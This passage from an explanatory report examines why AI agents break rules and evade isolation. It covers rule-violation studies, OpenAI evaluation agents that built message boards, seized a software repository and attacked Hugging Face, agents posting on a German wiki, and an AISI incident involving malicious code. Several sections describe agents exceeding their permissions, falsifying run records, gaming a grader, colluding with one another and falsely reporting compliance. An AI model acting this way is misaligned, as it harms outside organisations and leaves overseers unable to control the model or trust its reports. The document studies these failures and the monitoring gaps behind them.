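Lee and colleagues placed the rule either in the user's request or in an internal document that the agent had to read. They also ran each task with and without pressure to persist. Under pressure, the prompt told the agent "don't stop until it's fully done", and the software sent up to six automated reminders if it stopped early. Twelve openly available models broke the rule at these average rates:

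| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to persist | Pressure to persist |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The averages don't show how widely the models differed. When the rule was in a document and the agents were under pressure to persist, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1% of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7%. The tests included no closed models, such as Claude or the GPT-5 series.

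Few of the violations happened because the agent hadn't seen the rule. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule was in the agent's context before it first used a work tool. In a sample classified by another model, agents had usually written the rule down before breaking it, and their most common justification was the user's goal. After 60 of 178 violations, the agent falsely claimed compliance in its final report, so an operator can't rely on a blocked agent's own account. Repeating the rule in the request would prevent many violations, but the requester would have to know every rule that applies.

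An agent told to wait also has to keep that instruction in its context. Agent software often condenses a long history into a summary, which may omit the rule. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to plan the rollback of a software release but not carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a check failed. Two runs took the same first two steps and diverged only after one had lost the constraint. A blocked agent may therefore stop complying simply because the rule is no longer in its context.

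Other tests let agents ask for help or give up. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), every task lacks information that the agent can obtain only by asking a person. The benchmark includes only tasks that reference models completed at most 5% of the time without asking. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) has 12 tasks in which a data steward refuses a request, to test whether the agent admits that evidence is missing. One version gives the agent permission to stop, along with advice on how to act and information about scoring, so it cannot isolate the effect of the permission.

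*Permission Denied* (2026) studied coding agents under restrictions that the computing environment enforced. In the strictest setting, 675 of 2,051 trials included at least one blocked action. An agent that met a network restriction ran into it 10.5 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for restrictions on system privileges. Some of the repeats may be automatic retries by ordinary programs rather than attempts to get around the restriction.

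### Testing the inactivity explanation

If inactivity drives agents to seek contact, they should seek it even when it wouldn't help them. If they are pursuing an unfinished task, they should seek contact mostly when outside help would let them finish it. If what agents write while idle reflects the prompt and training text, it should vary with the model and the prompt's wording.

For blocked agents, the evidence favours the unfinished task as the cause of the extra violations. Lee and colleagues tested a version in which the software called the agent again whenever it stopped, but sent only an automated notice with no instruction to continue. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and rule position, the violation rate did not differ significantly from the rate without pressure, so keeping blocked agents running was not enough to produce the extra violations.

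The network attempts in *Permission Denied* support the same conclusion. Of 88 tasks, 14 produced no blocked actions of any kind, while five produced half the total. Those five included building a graphics program and counting the words and word fragments in a dataset, tasks for which an agent would normally download files.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic also found that negative emotion in the model's output during use came almost entirely from failed tasks. The Hugging Face attack also involved tasks that the agents could not solve. Because models in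 use nearly always have a task, the finding about emotion is weak evidence about idle agents.

For idle agents, the differences between models in Szeider's runs and in the conversations between copies best fit the explanation based on prompts and training. But none of these studies gave idle and busy agents the same forbidden channel and compared how often they used it, so the explanation based on inactivity lacks support but has not been ruled out.

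An experiment could do so by placing a harmless, monitored channel in each agent's sandbox, with a rule against using it. Every agent could read a file listing the other agents and what each one has. The three explanations predict different results for five groups:

| Group | Inactivity | Unfinished task | Prompt and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task, neutral prompt | Frequent use | Rare | Rare |
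| No task, prompt that encourages contact | Frequent | Rare | Frequent |
| Solvable task, prompt that encourages contact | Rare | Rare | Frequent |
| Blocked, neutral prompt, another agent has the missing item | Frequent | Frequent | Rare |
| Blocked, neutral prompt, no other agent can help | Frequent | Rare | Rare |

More than one explanation could be right, since training may also make agents persist with unfinished tasks. An experiment could therefore give half of the blocked agents the option of handing the task to a person, keeping the instructions equally long for both halves. If the unfinished task contributes to use of the channel, agents with that option should use the channel less.

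The experimenter would also have to separate waiting time from the number of times the software calls the model. An agent that is called more often has more chances to send a message, so the experimenter should measure attempts per call. Lee and colleagues used a simulated clock that agents could advance by waiting, and the same method could make an idle period look like an hour or a month without adding calls. If attempts per call rose with the apparent length of the period, that would support the inactivity explanation, though it wouldn't show that the agents felt bored.

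Each group would need about 430 independent runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10% of agents using the channel, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Five groups would take 2,150 runs per model. Szeider had three runs per model, while Lee and colleagues had 1,164.

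## The 2026 Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being evaluated, not serving customers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The case is an unusually well-documented example of a large group of agents evading isolation, but because of these test conditions it can't show how often customers' agents do so.

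Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on August 26, 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The other report, by OpenAI, also covers the models' training and the company's response.

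The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other route. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, Artifactory. The repository did not separate its users' activity, so agents could see traces of each other there.

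About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents and never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity safeguards off.

### The first message board and its erasure

Agents had been leaving messages in the repository for two months before the attack. On May 12, during training, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note asking for it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the repository, so they could do this without exploiting a security flaw. According to OpenAI, improvised channels often began when one agent stored a note for itself or tested what it could write, and another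 agent found the result and inferred that other agents were present.

By late May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden access. On June 26, agents running ExploitGym took administrator control of the repository. An alert the next day led security staff to the evaluation and its message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them.

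Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the repository caused an outage. Staff investigating the outage found the takeover and shut the repository down. On July 6 they replaced it with a new copy, which OpenAI says erased all the messages. They also revoked the shared credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used to take control. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

Agents were communicating again within a day. OpenAI dates the first new message to 16:01 UTC on July 8, and Wijk and colleagues found agents exchanging messages by 17:00, about 20 hours after the first runs in their records began. Another agent started what became the main board at about 23:00, unaware that one was already in use. It had concluded that the flaw it was supposed to use could not give it the flag, and it had noticed other agents using the repository, so it left a request for ideas. Three hours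 later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The return of communication shows that erasing messages is not enough if agents keep access to the resource that carried them. An agent needed only the permissions that let it install software to post on the new board. The return of communication does not show that agents can overcome a deliberate block on messages, because OpenAI had not tried to impose one. The incident response leaders did not yet understand the board's significance, and the repairs were aimed at the takeover. Erasing the messages also did not change the research model, which had been partly trained while the first board was active.

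### From a request for help to an attack

Within hours, agents on the main board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. They didn't submit these flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. The attack grew out of an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have achieved a perfect score with the flags they already had.

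The agents tried to falsify the records of their runs, replace the target programs with easier versions and interfere with the grading. Some also looked outside OpenAI for information about the grader. The agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. On July 10, a second agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. A third agent reproduced the method and shared it, and that afternoon a fourth became the first to run its own commands on the servers. The attack combined several agents' discoveries, which isolation would have kept them from sharing.

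About 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face before the first successful data extraction, and the share rose above 90% within hours afterward. The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to part of the company's infrastructure.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20, while investigating a separate alert.

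About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the evaluation. If the total was 20,000, about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. However, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

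After Hugging Face had locked the agents out, a later group of agents rediscovered the board, and on July 19 agents running a different internal model used material left in the repository to regain administrator control. This time OpenAI disabled 311 sections of the repository that had carried messages, and later removed the repository from the agents' environment.

### Why other agents joined

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 attackers gave in their written reasoning. Each attacker could have several reasons. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11.

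| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

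The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues say the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. The classifier's results support the second reading. It labeled the grader as the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. But most agents had both reasons, and the investigators found the two hard to separate and had no time to check the classification carefully. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, but hoped to find something useful and share it with the board.

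Only a quarter of these agents joined because of an assignment or a division of labour, so orders from a few leaders do not explain most of the participation. Even fewer joined to help others, but elsewhere on the board agents regularly posted discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues saw no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work while contributing nothing.

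Some agents reacted to the board with apparent delight. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". These agents were blocked rather than idle, and several immediately thought of asking for help, so their conduct fits the unfinished-task explanation better than explanations based on inactivity or a desire for company. Their written reasoning is only partial evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not fully explain what it does.

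### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the main board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, so it could work longer before its run ended. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent began assigning work to others and eventually coordinated hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it.

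Other agents took the lead in the attack on Hugging Face and assigned their peers to separate "lanes". Even so, most of the traffic was not instructions. An automatic classification of the messages and files found:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments, holds and vetoes | 3,810 |
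| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Coordination made up only about 5% of the total. The figures are approximate, because agents worded their messages in many different ways.

The agents developed rules for work that several of them depended on. One agent owned each shared file, and others could ask for a hold or veto a change. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It checked how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, then treated the lack of a reply as consent.

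Agents invented personal mailboxes twice, apparently independently. One agent created a mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent created its own because it found the main board too crowded, and this version spread. On July 13, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. The signatures gave agents some of the sender verification that a broker would provide, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

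### Agents that risked their own runs

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk failing its own task. Early on July 9, agents were trying to find out whether they could trigger a reset of their computing environment. One urged another, which had little budget left, to try a method that might crash it permanently. The second agent agreed, announced the test and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings on the board not to repeat it.

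The coordinator later appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets for such experiments. Recruiters could be insistent. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to postpone the test by two hours, a recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The agent mentioned fairness and the value to the group in its reasoning, and it apparently went ahead.

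Agents that made these sacrifices often gave up less than it seems. Many of the volunteers had already seen a flag that the group had worked out, and believed the grader would disqualify them for it. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". An agent that had proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its task because it estimated that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit. Agents were therefore more willing to help the group when they expected to lose little, although some accepted real risks.

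Wijk and colleagues believe that these experiments helped the group reach several results that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. But by July 13 the group had found no general way to fool the grader, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had distracted the agents from their goal.

### What the agents knew, and which ones refused

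The agents often recognised that their actions were out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it".

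A few agents held back. One came across the attack, called it malicious and stayed out of it. Another obtained a credential that let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to, for ethical reasons, but kept using other stolen credentials. A third considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access and asked the board for consent. A peer vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent obeyed. The agents were enforcing one limit while breaking others, since all this took place in a hijacked computing environment.

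None of the agents is known to have warned a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six in which an agent considered it. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their job, and others that they had no user to tell. Some treated the message board as an authority and raised the problem there instead. A way to report an impossible task might have helped, as it did in *ImpossibleBench*, but these agents did not look for one, so the lack of one cannot fully explain why they did not warn a person.

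### Weighing the explanations

The evidence is strongest for impossible tasks as the reason agents looked for help. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. Per task, the unsolved ones therefore came up about

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as often as the others.

ExploitGym's developers give a higher estimate of impossible tasks. They think about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks. OpenAI instead counted the 198 tasks (22%) that no model had answered correctly. Its test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so a task with no legitimate solution could drop out of the count if a model found the flag by another route. Some of the 198 tasks may also be possible but too difficult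 for any model tested so far.

An impossible task was not enough to make an agent use the board. If 20,000 agents had been spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had a task that no model had solved, but only 1,200 agents used the board.

Persistence may explain part of the difference. OpenAI reports that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason. Those agents also had more time to find the board, so this result does not separate persistence from run length. Agents running the research model made up 95% of the attackers, but this does not show that the model was more prone to join than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the reports do not give the number of agents launched with each model.

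Training to cooperate could explain why agents understood the board so quickly. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed earlier training, it found that agents had sometimes improvised channels when the tool was unavailable, and that training had reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training with the official tool. Testing this would require comparing the model with one trained without the tool, and OpenAI reports no such comparison. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

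The shared repository made the first contact possible. If it hadn't existed, or if each agent had been given a separate copy, an agent with an impossible task would have had nowhere obvious to leave a request. The repository mattered less once agents had internet access. Some then exchanged files through outside services, so closing the repository by then might not have been enough to separate them.

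OpenAI had disabled only part of its monitoring. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, but it still monitored models' written reasoning. That monitoring had focused on internal coding, not on research work such as these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In its preliminary tests, the instructions and software used in its products also reduced agents' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran these tests after it knew what to look for, and nobody outside the company has reported repeating them. Better monitoring would also have needed a better response, since the June alert had already led staff to the message board. Weak oversight explains why the agents could continue for so long, but it doesn't explain why they looked for each other.

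OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description fits the attack better than it fits the communication between agents that preceded it. Agents had been improvising message boards since May, and the first request for help was about a protein file, not a hacking task.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two, they received only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third, they received many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check whether these records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and found the probable author of six more. The final records are therefore nearly complete for the main board during the week of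 the attack.

They are much less complete for the periods before and after. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to July 13. Wijk and colleagues give the official starting date as June 26, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and the later attack on the company's own systems. The evidence that training encouraged the agents to cooperate therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

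The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but one overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, one described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent responsible had disguised it. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but cannot rule out further errors or deliberate deception.

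Agents falsified the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases that the investigators found were small tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both this and the investigators' finding can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators.

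There are also reasons to question the investigation's independence. OpenAI set its scope, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some figures, including details of the agents' budgets. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

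The investigators reply that they stand by their substantive claims, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the report. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back and providing more data when they pointed out gaps. The report differs from OpenAI's account on the agents' motives and the falsified records, which suggests that OpenAI did not dictate the findings. The restricted scope is a more serious limitation, because the investigators could not check OpenAI's account of how its models had learned to behave this way.

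## Other incidents and agents in ordinary use

Wijk and colleagues could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them the records. In the two months before the attack, other OpenAI agents left their messages on a public website, where outside researchers could read them without asking the company.

### A message board on an old wiki

In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on September 4, 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described about 18,000 posts by AI agents. Most of the activity was on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that had received 20 edits in the past decade. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to write to it and used the wiki as an unsanctioned channel.

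The agents had to look up facts on the web within a time limit. A run usually had five questions. In one example, the agent had 15 minutes 44 seconds for the first question, then a wait of 43 minutes 30 seconds. It did not know what the next question would be, but it could think, search and run experiments while it waited. Agents asked each other for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their sandbox restrictions. They also tried to predict the next questions.

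| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | An agent tries to edit a different public wiki, the first attempt the researchers know of |
| May 24 | An agent first succeeds in posting on DSE wiki, and agents begin to list useful links there |
| June 16 | Activity jumps, and agents start to write to each other directly |
| June 19 | An agent notices that the site's administrator is deleting pages and makes a backup |
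| June 20 | An agent posts a way around the sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reports that it worked |
| June 21 | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time |
| June 22 | The agents abruptly stop, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days |
| June 26 | Thirty-three addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki |
| July 1–2 | Agents make their last known edits |

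The wiki held lists of links for three weeks before agents used it for conversation. Similarly, the channels in OpenAI's software repository had often begun with notes that agents stored for themselves.

The only person visibly enforcing a rule on the site was its administrator, who took the pages for spam. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, at the peak the administrator deleted around 100 pages a day while the agents created roughly 400. Nine times, the agents replaced the front page with their own links and the administrator restored it. Deleting messages didn't stop the agents, as it didn't in OpenAI's repository. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably stopped the agents, because activity collapsed a day after the first visits from OpenAI's addresses. But the tests might simply have ended.

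The number of agents is uncertain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 3,700 distinct names, or about five posts per name, but the agents chose their own names, so one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. Reports also differ on the number of messages. Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions* gives more than 15,000 edits, while a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) refers to nearly 20,000 messages on public websites. The wiki does not reliably keep very short edits, so nobody outside OpenAI can make a complete count.

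### What the posts can't show

OpenAI first said it could not respond to a report it had not seen. A day after the report came out, it issued a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. OpenAI accepted that "our agents wrote to several internet sites" and said it had considered the case similar to misalignment it had already disclosed. It also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised a framework within weeks. The reports on the Hugging Face attack, published two months after OpenAI-linked addresses first visited the wiki, do not explicitly mention it.

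OpenAI's statement largely settles whose agents these were, but it doesn't explain why they behaved as they did. Von Arx and colleagues had only what the agents wrote on the site. The agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI holds, would be better evidence of their motives, though still partial. The researchers could not tell whether the runs were for training or testing. Some agents knew a restriction existed, since they discussed how to get around it. The posts don't show how many of the others knew, or how many agents had the same task and never looked for help.

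An agent waiting between questions is running with nothing it has to answer, which is close to being idle. However, the messages mostly served the task, which fits the explanation based on unfinished tasks better than one based on a desire for contact. The waits may have mattered only because they gave agents time to post. In the example above, the first wait took up 73% of the time from the start of the first question to the start of the second. If agents posted at a constant rate, 73% of their posts in that stretch would fall in the wait. To test whether waiting changed the rate, an investigator with OpenAI's records could compare posts per minute while agents waited and while they answered.

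The wiki agents had ordinary lookups with time limits, so agents may turn to each other even when a task is merely slow or hurried. This weakens one possible reading of the Hugging Face attack, that agents do so only when no model has ever solved the task, as was true of most tasks discussed there.

### How many more sites

Other people began finding similar traces within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. A volunteer group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Von Arx and colleagues added 10 sites to their report, and Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications*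 (2026) gives the same figure.

Most of these finds are much smaller than the original. Axios says they typically consist of a handful of posts, that much of the activity lacks independent confirmation, and that nobody has traced most of the sites to a particular company. Nolan (2026) gives two of the better-described examples in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July and left links to help each other. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Byrd told Nolan that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report. If so, the behaviour continued after activity on DSE wiki suddenly stopped.

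A search for known names and phrases will miss agents that used different ones, and it may wrongly include people who copied the known agents' style after the report appeared. The true number of sites may therefore be higher than the count, and until someone confirms each case, it may also be lower.

OpenAI's own review has found more cases. TimesLIVE's *OpenAI works to understand the full scope of agent activity* (2026) cites a person briefed on the matter, who estimated that by mid-September the company had found roughly two dozen incidents of agents acting in undesirable ways. The number has risen since, and OpenAI expects the review to take months. The review also found that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites.

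Many of these cases involve agents interacting with websites, with no sign of contact between agents, so counting them all would exaggerate how often agents evade isolation from each other. OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its models had taken information from sites run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but said it had found no unauthorised access. However, Engadget's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* reports that an agent got the Census data using login details it had found online. According to Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, agents that appeared to come from OpenAI also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports OpenAI's position that most of the activity reviewed so far was routine research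 on public pages.

### The UK tests of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the number of runs behind its own incident, which isn't known for the cases above. AISI's *Incident Report* covers an evaluation in which agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet.

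AISI gives the number of runs for two of the models and says that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

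One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and material that it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that kept it away from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. The machines did not isolate the runs from each other. Every agent could reach the same public website, so an agent that had finished could affect one that had not started.

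This contact makes the percentages less informative than they look. If later agents acted partly because of what an earlier one had left, the nine Mythos 5 runs are not nine independent decisions. AISI says most of the actions were part of a sustained line of activity by one agent. The absence of cases in the other five models' 44 runs is also weak evidence. Even if those runs were independent and the five models shared one underlying rate, a rate of 6.6% would still produce no cases 5% of the time.

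AISI's agents broke fewer explicit rules than OpenAI's. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It had not told the agents not to use the internet against real people or deceive anyone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. Some prompts also contained an error that led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. The error explains part of the behaviour, but agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the situation was fictional.

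The actions took place between July 25 and July 28. On July 28, an alert about unusual data transfers led staff to the agents, and the staff stopped every run within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran.

### How a rule lapses without anyone repealing it

AISI kept allowing open internet access after the judgement behind it was out of date. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, but as models became more capable, the same permission let them do more without anybody deciding to widen it. AISI says it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. It already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, and it now intends to require a justification each time it grants internet access.

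Permissions can also widen through many small approvals. Suppose the example firm's payroll agent has to ask a manager before it opens a new file or contacts a new service, and the manager grants a standing permission each time to avoid being interrupted again. If the agent receives two standing permissions a week and needs each for only four weeks, it will hold 104 after a year and use about eight. Each grant was reasonable at the time, but nobody decided that the agent should have all 104. Unnecessary permissions get less attention than missing ones because they don't stop work or cause other trouble until something misuses them.

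The number of approvals doesn't show whether the manager is still enforcing the rule. Suppose the agent sends 40 requests a day, of which one in 500 deserves refusal. A manager who reads every request correctly will approve 99.8% of them, while one who approves everything without reading will approve 100%. In a five-day week with 200 requests, the chance that no bad request arrives is

(1 − 1/500)^200 ≈ 0.67.

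In two weeks out of three, the two managers would therefore leave identical records. A high approval rate may mean that the agent asks only for reasonable things, or that the manager has stopped checking. Reid and colleagues suggest planting errors, which can show which explanation is right. If someone added ten unacceptable requests in a week, the careful manager would refuse all ten and the other would refuse none.

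Attention fades because the careful manager reads about 500 requests, over two and a half working weeks, for each one that needs refusing. Everyone waiting for the agent notices the delay, but nobody sees the incidents that refusals prevent. If the manager starts to approve requests by reflex, the software still requests permission, the log still fills with approvals, and the written rule still requires a person to review every request.

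Alerts can become ineffective in a similar way. A letter from Representative Casar's office says that OpenAI let evaluations continue after the June alert and after a second one on July 5. An alert restrains agents only if someone with the authority to stop the run considers the alert serious enough to do so.

### Agents with open contact

Operators don't try to keep agents apart on Moltbook, the social platform for agents. Soon after its launch in early 2026, the platform reported 2,129 agents, more than 200 communities and over 10,000 posts, according to Brown (2026), a journalist at *Reason*. In one post, a purported agent asked whether agents should create a language that only they could understand, so they could communicate without human oversight.

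That post would be alarming if an agent had written it unprompted, but readers cannot tell from the text alone whether one did. A person might have written it through an agent's account, or told an agent to write something provocative. An agent might also have written it without specific instructions, after its owner sent it to a site full of similar posts. To find out which happened, a researcher would need the owner's instructions and a record of the agent's run. Publicly proposing a private language is also different from using one, which observers might not recognise.

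The evidence that agents wrote the posts is stronger for DSE wiki than for Moltbook. The wiki posts followed the questions of a timed task, many appeared faster than any person could post, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents wrote to several sites. The wiki agents also got around a ban on writing, whereas Moltbook exists for agents to post on, so conversation there is not evidence of circumvention, even if agents wrote all of it by themselves.

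Problems can arise on open platforms even when no one breaks a rule. The prompt-injection attempts on Moltbook were possible because any participant could post text that the others would read. In the AI Village, an imaginary contact list spread through permitted channels, with no adversary involved. Isolating the agents would have stopped the list from spreading, but it would also have prevented the cooperation that the experiment was set up to observe.

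### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

The number of known cases is a poor measure of how common circumvention is. The best-documented list comes from METR, which assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in early 2026. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that such agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. For that report, METR collected cases in which agents had clearly acted against a user's intention. METR continues to update the list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which now contains 44 cases.

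The cases came from three sources:

| Source | Cases | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared | 18 | The most interesting ones from a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating |
| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for them, and METR kept those with enough detail |
| Companies taking part in the assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

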